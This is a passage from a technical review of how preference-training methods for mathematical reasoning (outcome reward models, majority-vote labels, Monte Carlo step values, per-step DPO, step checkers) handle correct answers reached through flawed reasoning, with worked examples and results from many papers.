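Developers who cannot pay experts to grade reasoning can still choose where their outcome labels come from. A rule-based verifier marks each response right or wrong, so all the right ones tie. *BPO* (2025) ranked eight responses per problem by final answer and paired the highest with the lowest, which amounted to pairing an arbitrary right response with an arbitrary wrong one.

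An outcome reward model instead gives each response a score, usually an estimated probability that it is correct. Responses with the same answer can get different scores, so a developer can use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. Once trained, the model needs no reference answers, so it can also label responses to new problems. Whether selecting by score keeps flawed positives out of the chosen responses depends on what the scores measure.

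### How an outcome reward model learns

To train an outcome reward model, developers have a language model write many solutions to problems with known answers. A verifier gives each solution $y$ a label $z$, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. A second language model then learns to predict the label. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, give the usual loss, binary cross-entropy:

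$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[ z_i \log r(x_i, y_i) + (1 - z_i) \log (1 - r(x_i, y_i)) \big],$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the predicted probability that response $y$ to problem $x$ is correct.

A flawed positive has the same label, 1, as a sound solution, so this loss doesn't train the model to tell them apart. An outcome model that could reliably solve every problem would score all correct answers near 1, and would rank them no better than a verifier does. Outcome models score correct responses differently only because they can't reliably determine the answer and use the steps as evidence of whether it is right.

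Suppose an outcome model can distinguish the methods used in responses but not right answers from wrong ones. Its loss is lowest when each response's score equals its method's success rate. In the earlier example, the scores would be 0.33 for responses with flaw F, 0.75 for those with shortcut G and 0.5 for the rest, so picking the top-scoring response would remove F from the chosen side and fill it with G. A sound method that succeeded 92% of the time would outrank G. The outcome model therefore scores sound reasoning highest only if it is the most reliable route to the right answer, and DPO on answer labels favours sound reasoning under the same condition.

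*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more general result about models that write out their thinking before predicting an outcome. If the validity of the steps nearly determines the outcome, the thinking must carry information about that validity, even if only the prediction is rewarded. The paper describes this condition as natural in mathematics. But flawed positives reach the correct answer despite invalid steps, so the condition weakens as they become more common.

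In ProcessBench, human checkers found flawed reasoning in 3.5% of correct-answer solutions on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These shares give an idea of how much the link between sound reasoning and a correct answer weakens. If a model solves 80% of GSM8K problems soundly and 3.5% of its correct answers are flawed, knowing whether a response is sound removes about 82% of the uncertainty (measured as entropy) about whether its answer is right. If a model solves 20% of Omni-MATH problems soundly and 51.8% of its correct answers are flawed, knowing this removes only about 31%.

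A right answer is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning when there are few possible answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better and wrote a critique to justify the choice. The rate of right choices with flawed critiques was 26% to 44%, depending on the model, whereas right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500. The critique rates are based on similarity to human critiques, so some critiques counted as flawed may be valid but unusual.

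For true-or-false logic questions, *Logical Reasoning with Outcome Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling* (2025) adds examples of forced reasoning to the outcome model's training data. The method tells a language model that the answer is "True" even when the correct answer is "False", and the language model often distorts its argument to support the answer it was given. The outcome model then learns from these arguments as negative examples.

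### The GSM8K comparison of 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the founding comparison of final-answer labels, outcome models and step labels. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter language model with two starting points. In the few-shot start, the prompt contained five worked examples, and the model never trained on human-written solutions. In the supervised start, the model first trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions.

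In each of five rounds, the model wrote 96 solutions per training problem and was then trained by supervised fine-tuning on the ones a selection rule kept. In the runs that began with few-shot prompting, selection by final answer kept every solution with the right answer, while selection by outcome model kept only the solution that model scored highest. Training used no rejected responses, so it was not preference training.

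The outcome model predicted after every step whether the finished solution would reach the right answer. A step-supervised model predicted whether all the steps so far were correct. It started from the outcome model's parameters and learned from human labels on 1,560 solutions. In the third kind of training, the step-supervised model picked the best of 96 candidates at each step.

At test time, each system again wrote 96 solutions and showed one. Systems with a reward model added up its scores for the solutions that reached each answer, chose the answer with the highest total and showed that answer's best-scoring solution. Systems without one chose the most common answer and showed a random solution that reached it.

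Annotators then checked each system's solutions to 200 problems for major mistakes. All of these solutions had correct final answers. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. A model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

Two annotators marked each solution. The averages below are the published shares of flawed solutions. The last two columns give the range, depending on whether both annotators had to find an error or only one.

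| Start | Selection in training | Selection at test time | Average | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answer | Majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Few-shot | Final answer | Outcome model | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |
| Few-shot | Outcome model | Outcome model | 5.5% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Supervised | None | Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Supervised | None | Outcome model | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
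| Supervised | None | Step-supervised model | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Supervised | Final answer | Outcome model | 3.7% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Supervised | Outcome model | Outcome model | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Supervised | Step-supervised model | Step-supervised model | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% |

Uesato and colleagues emphasise three of these figures: 12.4% for selection by final answer, 5.5% for selection by outcome model and 3.8% for the system trained with step labels. They conclude that a low flawed share requires step labels or a reward model that imitates them. The three systems differed less in final-answer error rate, at 16.6%, 13.8% and 12.9%.

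### Which differences survive

The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% is about 2.4 standard errors with 200 solutions per system, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But it comes entirely from solutions that only one annotator faulted. Both annotators found errors in 2.1% of solutions (about four) with final-answer selection and 2.6% (about five) with outcome-model selection.

These disputed cases are hard to interpret. The two annotators agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Selecting with an outcome model may have reduced subtle errors, or it may have produced clearer wording that annotators objected to less.

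The gap between 5.5% and 3.8% is less than one standard error, and the two systems had different starting points. With the supervised start, in which the model first learned from human-written solutions, all three ways of selecting training solutions ended between 3.4% and 3.8%, so the choice of labeller made no visible difference.

The strongest evidence comes from selection at test time. For the model trained only on human-written solutions, replacing the majority vote with the outcome model cut the flawed share from 11.4% to 4.4%. Errors found by both annotators fell from 4.8% to 0.6%, and errors found by either fell from 18.0% to 8.3%. All three drops exceed 2.5 standard errors. The few-shot model also improved on all three measures.

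This comparison closely resembles the choice a developer faces when building preference pairs. Majority voting picks a random solution from those with the most common answer, much as the standard recipe takes any response with the correct answer. The outcome model picks the highest-scoring solution, which favoured sound reasoning on grade-school problems.

### Agreement with step labels

Uesato and colleagues also compared the outcome model's predictions with human step labels. Across 913 steps from 162 solutions, the predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77%, even though the model was trained on outcome labels.

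Part of this difference is almost automatic. If a solution goes wrong at its fourth step, its first step has the step label "correct" but the outcome label "incorrect". An outcome model given only the first step cannot detect the later error, so it will probably predict success, which matches the step label.

The last step is a better test, because the two labels differ there only for flawed positives. The outcome model again agreed more with the step labels, so it must have marked more of the flawed positives as incorrect than as correct. But the 162 solutions probably included few flawed positives. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that the result may depend on the subject, since wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to the right answer.

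### What else the scores respond to

Outcome models can also learn to use features unrelated to whether the steps are valid. An unusually long solution may indicate that the problem was hard for the language model, and a familiar-looking answer may be more likely to be right. Learning any such pattern lowers the training loss if the pattern predicts correctness. Scoring by familiar answers would be especially unhelpful, because a flawed positive has the same answer as a sound solution.

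Xu and colleagues removed or changed parts of reward models' input to test what the models use. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama outcome model picked the best of eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter model. They averaged accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Input to the outcome model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection, one solution per problem | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
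| Full solution without the question | 32.2% |
| Second half of the solution steps removed | 32.6% |
| Full solution with a different problem's question | 24.0% |

The outcome model kept about 70% of its benefit without seeing the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent and do not verify that it answers the problem. That conclusion may be too strong, because solutions often restate the quantities in a question, so some of its information remains when the question is removed. The fall to 24.0% with a mismatched question also shows that the model does use the question. A similar model trained with step labels followed the same pattern, with 33.0% for the full question, 31.1% without it and 23.2% with a mismatched one.

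Consistency is still useful evidence. A consistency check could catch an arithmetic slip or a contradiction between two steps, but it could easily miss an unproved assumption that the solution applies consistently, such as that the largest triangle is equilateral.

Outcome models are less reliable at locating the error. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows two solutions in which an outcome model's scores fluctuate from step to step and match the steps' correctness poorly. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) attributes such failures to the difficulty of working out which steps caused a right or wrong answer. It therefore trains a model on final answers on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. Building preference pairs from whole responses doesn't require finding the exact error, so an outcome model that locates errors poorly could still rank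 responses usefully.

### Harder mathematics

A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter outcome model to select from up to 256 solutions to each AIME problem, and had humans check the results. Accuracy rose with more samples, but the gap between correct answers and sound solutions remained, and the share of flawed solutions still rose with difficulty.

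Step labels also seem to help more on competition problems than on GSM8K. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an experiment on MATH in which a step-supervised system solved 78% of problems, well above the rate for the outcome-supervised system. The experiment measured accuracy, not flawed reasoning, and the step-supervised system used a very large set of human labels.

Such a gap may also be avoidable. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards, as long as the data cover enough of the possible solutions. The paper therefore attributes gaps seen in practice to the algorithms. But a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning earns the full outcome reward, so learning efficiently from that reward would not necessarily make the reasoning sound.

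### Pairs built from scores

*HS-STaR* (2025) builds preference pairs by separating right responses from wrong ones, then ranking each group by reward score. It pairs the best-scoring right response with the best-scoring wrong one, the second with the second, and so on until the smaller group runs out.

If a problem has 12 right responses and 4 wrong ones, this method uses only the 4 highest-scoring right responses. But if it has 2 right responses and 14 wrong ones, the method uses both right responses as chosen ones, whatever their scores. So the ranking doesn't filter out any right responses on hard problems, where flawed positives are most common. Requiring a minimum score for chosen responses would fix this, but it would also exclude some hard problems.

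Scores can also distinguish between two responses that both have the right answer. In Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi's *Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025), which mainly used a step checker, the best- and worst-scoring solutions both had the right answer in 68% of cases. The researchers thought these pairs lacked contrast, so they had a smaller model write wrong solutions instead. Some of the discarded pairs may have contrasted sound reasoning with flawed reasoning, a difference that an answer check cannot detect when both answers are right.

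A different risk of relying on scores alone is that the chosen answer may be wrong. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) compared several reward models on GSM8K before building preference pairs. The worst scored a wrong solution above the reference solution in more than 12% of cases, although its next version was much better. The results show how much the choice of model matters, but they don't measure how often outcome models make this mistake, because the models tested were general reward models.

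### Majority votes as labels

Developers can also label problems that lack reference answers by treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on pairs from each of three sources, each time for two rounds and using a loss with DPO and likelihood terms.

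| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Reference answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Majority vote | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |

Majority voting nearly matched the reference answers. The reward model did much worse on GSM8K, partly because it more often ranked a wrong answer above a right one. Its training data included human step labels, so it was not a pure outcome model.

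On MATH, the reward model's disadvantage is less clear. The majority-vote method also gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in votes, and without this weighting it scored 18.7%, only 0.7 points above the reward model. The reward model was slightly ahead after the first round. The comparison therefore favours majority voting on easy problems but gives little evidence about harder ones.

Prasad and colleagues used a problem only if enough of the eight sampled responses agreed. Raising the required share from 10% to 50% on MATH improved the labels and increased first-round accuracy from 15.4% to 17.4%. At 70%, the labels improved further, but fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

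This threshold could also keep out flawed positives, though Prasad and colleagues measured only accuracy. In the earlier example, most correct responses to the hard problems had flawed reasoning, but only 14.5% of all responses to those problems were correct, so the right answer would rarely get half the votes. But if a shortcut often leads to the same wrong answer, that answer can win the vote, and training then reinforces the shortcut.

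Majority-vote labels can keep working for several rounds. In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) first labelled solutions by comparing them with GPT-4o's answers. Training on these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 61.4% to 66.7%. Three rounds of majority-vote labels then brought it to 67.8%, 68.6% and 68.2%. Some of the pairs compared partial solutions by how often they led to the labelled answer, so the gains do not come from whole-response labels alone.

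Majority votes have beaten correct-answer labels in one setting. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained models to judge responses to questions about images. Pairs built by majority vote improved results by an average of 8.6% and 9.5% over correct-answer pairs on two benchmarks. The paper suggests that a correct preferred answer does not guarantee valid reasoning in the judgment. But majority voting also produced more pairs, and its results fell when both methods used the same number of pairs, so better reasoning is not the only explanation.

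### When the verifier misreads an answer

When a rule-based verifier marks a correct answer wrong because of its form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2, the response moves from the chosen side to the rejected side. If this happens at the same rate to responses with sound and flawed reasoning, the share of chosen responses with flawed reasoning stays the same.

In the example with F and G, suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of the 50 correct responses. The difference between the chosen and rejected frequencies then shrinks from −0.20 to −0.18 for F and from +0.20 to +0.18 for G. Training still discourages F and encourages G, but slightly less strongly. The errors matter more if they favour one kind of reasoning. For instance, a verifier that accepts only decimals would reject exact derivations that end in $\sqrt{3}/2$ and accept numerical guesses that end in 0.866.

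Learned reward models can help with answers in unexpected forms, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes. An outcome model learns from the verifier's labels, including the mistaken ones, but because its training averages over many examples, it may give a high score to a well-reasoned solution that the verifier misread. If the verifier consistently rejects one format, though, the outcome model will learn to reject it too.

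Accepting wrong answers is a separate problem, and experiments on program code show how much it can matter. Jiao and colleagues ran preference training on the same problems with either about five reference tests per problem or about ten tests written by models. Only 63% of the model-written tests were correct, yet they led to a slightly higher score, 17.4% against 16.9%. When they cut the number of model-written tests to no more than the number of reference tests, the score fell to 14.8%. They attribute the benefit of extra tests to catching wrong programs that pass a smaller set.

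## Scoring steps by whether they lead to the right answer

Verifiers, outcome reward models and majority votes all label whole responses, but checking final answers can also score individual steps without anyone judging whether those steps are valid. The model completes a partial solution many times, a verifier checks the final answers, and the fraction that are right becomes the score of the partial solution's last step. Math-Shepherd applied this idea to mathematical reasoning in 2023, and it became a common substitute for human step labels.

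### Step value and advantage

Let $y_{1:i}$ be the first $i$ steps of a response to a problem $x$. The value of step $i$ is the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from there. A developer can estimate it by sampling $N$ continuations and counting the number $M_i$ that succeed:

$$Q_i = \Pr(\text{right final answer} \mid x, y_{1:i}), \qquad \hat{Q}_i = \frac{M_i}{N}.$$

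This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one that comes from random samples. Setlur and colleagues also use a step's advantage, which is the change in value that the step brings:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1},$$

where $Q_0$ is the model's success rate from the problem alone.

Suppose a shop raises the price of an 80-dollar jacket by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. A model answers that the jacket now costs 80 dollars, and a developer samples eight continuations from each point in the model's response.

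| Response so far | Right continuations | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | |
| Step 1: the price rises to 80 × 1.25 = 100 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.25 |
| Step 2: a quarter of the original price is 20 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.625 |
| Step 3: the price falls to 100 − 20 = 80 | 0 of 8 | 0 | −0.25 |

The right answer is 75 dollars, because the cut is a quarter of 100. The mistake is in step 3, but the value falls most at step 2, a true statement that makes the model more likely to subtract the wrong amount.

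The three advantages add up to −0.625, the final outcome (0) minus the starting value (0.625). The advantages of any complete response add up this way because the values in between cancel. Advantages therefore divide a response's outcome among its steps without anyone having to assess the reasoning.

Small samples make these estimates noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that a second round of sampling could give a different count, so a reward model that treats the fraction as exact may learn the noise. In the jacket example, the standard error of step 1's advantage is about 0.21, so the apparent gain could easily be due to chance. The fall at step 2 is more than three standard errors.

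Developers can use the fraction as a soft label or convert it into a hard label, which marks a step correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives formulas for both. A hard label would mark step 2 correct and step 3 incorrect, which happens to match whether the steps are valid.

### Per-step DPO

Setlur and colleagues used step values to build preference pairs. Their full procedure, per-step DPO, works as follows.

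1. Fine-tune a model on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This model is both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.
2. For each problem, take a complete solution with the right answer as the chosen response.
3. Sample wrong responses from the fine-tuned model, eight per problem in most experiments.
4. Estimate the value of every step in each wrong response, and find the first step with the lowest value.
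5. Cut the response off after that step and use the shortened version as the rejected response.
6. Sample right responses too, and look in each for the first step whose value is low relative to the others. Cut the response off there and use this opening as another rejected response.
7. Train with the ordinary DPO loss on all these pairs.

Most of their experiments left out stage 6. That stage can put part of a response that reached the right answer on the rejected side of a preference pair, which never happens under the standard recipe.

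They estimated values from the best of five continuations. If a single continuation succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of five succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - q)^5$, so a value of 0.25 becomes 0.76. This reduces the noise, because most values move close to 1. They took only one best-of-five sample per step, so each estimate was 1 or 0, and they looked for the first step after which all five continuations failed. In the jacket problem, this would be step 2 about 24% of the time and step 3 otherwise.

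The search for a failing step comes from *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which calls such a step the first pit. But *Self-Explore* builds the pair differently. It moves all the steps before the pit into the prompt, uses a successful continuation from that point as the chosen response, and rejects only the pit. In the jacket example, the prompt would include steps 1 and 2, the chosen response would subtract 25, and the rejected response would subtract 20. The sound first step is then in neither response, so DPO does not lower its probability. In Setlur and colleagues' procedure, the rejected response still contains that step, and DPO lowers its probability unless the chosen solution begins the same way.

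Setlur and colleagues also prove that, in an ideal version of the method, the best policy under DPO multiplies each step's original probability by $e^{A_i/\beta}$, before rescaling. The proof assumes that the two responses in each pair share an opening and differ in the next step, and that higher-advantage steps are more likely to be the chosen ones. The formula has no separate term for whether a step is valid. With the $\beta = 0.3$ they used on GSM8K, an advantage of +0.25 would multiply a step's probability by about 2.3, and one of −0.625 would cut it to about an eighth.

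### A needless step in a correct solution

One of their examples is a flawed positive of the kind that stage 6 can catch. Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars and has half the money. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give her twice as much. The problem asks how much more she needs. The model's response runs as follows:

1. The grandparents gave 2 × 15 = 30.
2. Betty received 30 + 15 = 45 in total.
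3. The total amount of money Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200.
4. Betty needs 100 / 2 = 50 in total.
5. She still needs to save 50 − 45 = 5.

The multiplication in step 3 is correct, but the claim is false, and the response never uses or withdraws the 200. The final answer is right, so the standard recipe could still make this a chosen response.

Setlur and colleagues estimated the advantage of each step and found that the needless one had a notably low advantage. This makes sense because a continuation that relies on the 200 will subtract the wrong amounts and miss the answer. The printed response still reached the right answer, but many others would not. Stage 6 would reject the first three steps and prefer a complete solution with the right answer.

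### What training on step values gained

In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning needed about eight times as many synthetic problems to match per-step DPO, and twice as many to match fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions.

The gain in accuracy is smaller than the eightfold figure suggests, because errors fell slowly as synthetic problems were added. In the paper's fits, the error rate under supervised fine-tuning fell in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. At those rates, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The comparison also leaves out computation. Sampling five continuations per step for eight wrong responses of ten steps each takes 400 continuations for a single problem.

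Per-step DPO also repaired much of the damage from the experiment that inserted bad steps into correct solutions, raising the damaged model's accuracy by more than 6 points. The test was favourable, however, because the researchers had picked steps after which the model usually failed, and per-step DPO identifies bad steps in the same way. The recovery shows that the method can undo harm from low-value steps, but not that it can undo harm from invalid steps that tend to lead to the right answer.

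Adding rejected openings from right responses lowered the error rate on MATH further at every dataset size tested. This is the most relevant result for flawed positives, because these pairs train the model to avoid steps that an outcome label would reward. But the experiments measured accuracy, so the size of any reduction in flawed reasoning is unknown.

Hwang and colleagues found similar gains over pairs chosen by final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, those pairs gave 74.8% on GSM8K and 34.9% on MATH, while the step pairs gave 78.5% and 37.7%. Also rejecting the steps after the pit reduced the scores to 75.9% and 36.8%, perhaps because those steps often contain sound reasoning from a wrong number.

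They also had GPT-4 rate solutions to 100 GSM8K problems from 1 to 5. The average correctness rating rose from 4.15 with answer-based pairs to 4.28 with step pairs, and the average for logical robustness rose from 4.19 to 4.27. The sample was not limited to right answers, so higher accuracy alone could explain these small differences.

Hwang and colleagues tried to estimate more carefully which steps are hopeless by raising the number of continuations per step from 4 to 32. The average first pit on MATH moved from step 1.9 to step 3.1, but accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. Their explanation is that a step can leave the right answer within reach and still be a poor choice. If one continuation in ten succeeds, for instance, 32 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so the search won't mark the step as a pit even though it usually leads to failure.

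### Value and validity

Hwang and colleagues assume that when a problem has many possible answers, a solution that reaches the right one has only correct steps. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) builds this assumption into its definition of a correct step. A step is correct if it appears in at least one solution with the right answer, so any solution with an incorrect step must have a wrong answer. This definition rules out flawed positives. For example, it counts cancelling the sixes in 16/64 as a correct step because the result, 1/4, is right.

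In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that a step checker should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas continuations estimate the chance of future success. To see how much this difference matters, they trained step checkers on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench. The scores below are F1 scores, which here combine accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one. The last column shows how often the answer was right when the checker picked one of eight responses, averaged over seven benchmarks.

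| Source of step labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Prompted model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Continuations gave the best labels for finding errors in grade-school problems and by far the worst for Olympiad problems, where flawed positives are common. On average, the better a checker was at picking right answers, the worse it was at finding errors. The accuracy differences are small, and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, did better than all three checkers. Still, a checker that is good at picking right answers can evidently be poor at finding bad steps.

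*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from continuations with the human labels in ProcessBench and found mistakes in both directions. A weak model may fail after a valid step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it, while a strong model may repair an invalid step and still reach the right answer, so that the label places the error too late or misses it. Using a stronger model therefore leads to fewer mistakes of the first kind but more of the second. *GenPRM* (2025) also notes that continuations can fail on hard problems even when the original step is correct, and adjusts the number of continuations to the difficulty of the problem.

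Ding and colleagues correct for the model's ability by dividing a step's value by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. In the jacket example, step 2 would rise from 0.25 to 0.25/0.625 = 0.4. To save computation, they do not run continuations on responses that already have the right answer, since eight continuations from each step of a ten-step response would make 80. Instead, they accept these responses as sound if the model usually solves the problem. This is reasonable for easy problems, but it lets through any flawed positives that occur there.

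Whether this method catches a flaw depends on what usually happens after it.

| Step | Valid? | Effect on value | Treatment by per-step DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless "100 × 2 = 200" in the wallet problem | No | Falls | Can be rejected |
| Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | No | Stays high or rises | Kept |
| Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the problem asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | No | Hardly changes | Kept |
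| True remark that tempts the model into an error | Yes | Falls | Can be rejected |
| Sound but difficult approach that the model cannot finish | Yes | Falls | Can be rejected |

A harmful detour like the one in the wallet problem lowers the chance of reaching the right answer, so it gets a lower score from continuations even when the original response recovers. But a successful shortcut raises that chance, so it scores as a good step. If the model remembers the right answer and can write it down after almost any derivation, every step has a value near 1, including the wrong ones, and no step's advantage stands out.

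Step values assign credit within a response more precisely than whole-response labels do, but training still favours the same methods. If the model commits to a method in its first step, the advantage of that step is the method's success rate minus the model's overall success rate. In the earlier example, that is 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25 for shortcut G and 0.33 − 0.50 = −0.17 for flaw F.

Step values also depend on the reference answer. In another example from Setlur and colleagues, the problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 1AB3 has. The response converts each digit into four binary digits and answers 16, which Setlur and colleagues list as correct. The true answer is 13, because the three leading zeros do not count. GPT-4 or Gemini had evidently supplied a wrong reference answer. A continuation that dropped the zeros would count as a failure, so the step that correctly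 drops them would have a low value.

### How training can entrench a shortcut

Setlur and colleagues describe how an error in estimating a step's advantage can grow during training. Suppose most continuations contain a spurious step but still reach the right answer on the training problems. The step then appears to have a high advantage, and training makes it more common. The model learns to rely on it, so the next estimate is even higher. They call this a downward spiral. The more the estimates overstate the advantages, the less improvement their theory guarantees.

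They demonstrated a related failure on an artificial task. The model gets a list of the connections in a small graph, where two paths lead away from a central node, and must give the path to one of the two ends. In one example, the paths from node 8 are 8–3–10–1 and 8–17–14–13, and the target is 13. The hard part is choosing 17 over 3, which requires tracing the path back from 13. After that, the model can copy the remaining nodes from the list.

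A small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on 30,000 such graphs tended to memorise the first move for each training graph. On new graphs it therefore guessed between two paths and was right about half the time. Setlur and colleagues then applied per-step DPO from different points in the fine-tuning.

- From iteration 60, before the model had memorised much, test error fell sharply.
- From iteration 200, where error on held-out graphs was lowest, test error also fell sharply.
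- From iteration 580, after the model had memorised the training graphs, per-step DPO did no better than more fine-tuning.

By iteration 580, the memorised first move nearly always led to the right answer on the training graphs. Its estimated value matched that of the easy moves after it, so the estimates provided no signal to change it. The method detected the weakness only before the model had learned the shortcut well. Estimating values on graphs outside the training set would probably have exposed the problem, since the memorised moves do not work there. For their mathematics experiments, Setlur and colleagues sampled solutions from a model they had fine-tuned for only two passes through the data, instead of the usual five.

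### Where later methods get their step labels

Later methods for scoring steps still take many of their labels from final answers. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) samples 32 solutions per problem, gives every step the outcome label of its solution, and trains a reward model to predict those labels. This avoids sampling extra continuations, because the rest of each solution serves as the single continuation from each of its steps. The labels are therefore very noisy estimates of step value, but the reward model averages over many of them. Using more continuations changed the reward model's results by only about a point.

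Their loss then weights the steps of a chosen response by

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for step $i$, between 0 and 1. In a rejected response, the sign of $\gamma$ is reversed so that low-scoring steps get the most weight. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 77.7% to 81.4%, while plain DPO lowered it to 70.7%.

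The weighting does little to keep training from reinforcing a bad step, though. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.5$, so a step with a score of 0 still gets 61% of the weight of a step with a score of 1. Training pushes up the probability of every step in a chosen response, by different amounts. The weights also add up to 1 in each response, which shrinks the updates and removes the advantage of having more steps. Some of the improvement over plain DPO may come from this normalization.

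*MDPO* (Lin, 2025) combines three sources of labels. It pairs whole solutions by their final answers. It labels an individual inference unreliable if continuations have a higher error rate after that step than before it, which is the same as a negative estimated advantage. It uses GPT-4 to find calculation errors, and only those labels involve a judgment of validity. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.2% to 56.5% on MATH, compared with 54.6% for DPO, but it also used a different loss, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. The rule for inferences is sensitive to noise. If a step leaves the true error rate unchanged at one half, estimates from eight continuations before it and eight after it will show an increase about 40% of the time.

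*Beyond Step Pruning* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) takes the chosen steps from reference solutions. The rejected step is whatever the model writes next from the same point. This is a form of self-play, in which the model learns to prefer the reference over its own attempt. The method doesn't check the model's step, so it can reject a valid alternative. It uses final answers when selecting which pairs to keep. It multiplies the reference step's estimated advantage by a measure of how unlikely the model was to write that step, and keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

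A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pairs averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks, against 52.5% for ordinary DPO, with 12% as many tokens in the chosen responses. A random selection of the same size gave 52.0%, so the scoring mattered. Selecting steps with reward models trained on human step labels gave 54.1% and 53.8%. That comparison is a weak test of whether judging validity helps, because the candidates were all reference steps and most were presumably valid already. Unlike the standard recipe, the method also works on problems that the model never solves.

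*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) prefers steps with higher value, meaning steps from which the model is more likely to solve the problem. It estimates this value with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that reduces computation by not running many continuations from every step.

You can't always tell from a method's name or format where its labels come from. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge that writes out its reasoning about each step, but the judge learns from labels that depend on final answers. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares its method with a version of Step-DPO that uses Math-Shepherd labels, which are based on continuations. The original Step-DPO instead used GPT-4 to find the first wrong step.

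## Judging whether each step is valid

If a step is scored by how often continuations from it reach the right answer, any shortcut that usually leads there gets a high score. A step checker that judges validity checks whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. By that standard, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 is invalid, even if the model always goes on to give the right answer.

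Developers can use such judgments in preference training in four main ways:

- They can drop flawed positives, so that every chosen response has sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.
- They can demote flawed positives, which means rejecting them in favour of sound responses with the same correct answer.
- They can pair a valid step with an invalid one after a shared opening, as Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) did in *Step-DPO*.
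- They can mark every step good or bad and train on the marks, as Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) did in *Step-KTO*.

### Dropping or demoting flawed positives

The example with flaw F and shortcut G shows how much the choice between dropping and demoting matters. Of the 50 responses with the correct answer, 25 are sound, 10 contain F and 15 use G. Of the 50 with a wrong answer, 20 contain F, 5 use G and 25 contain other errors. The first DPO update pushes a flaw up or down in proportion to $f_w - f_l$, its frequency among chosen responses minus its frequency among rejected ones. The results below assume a step checker that makes no mistakes.

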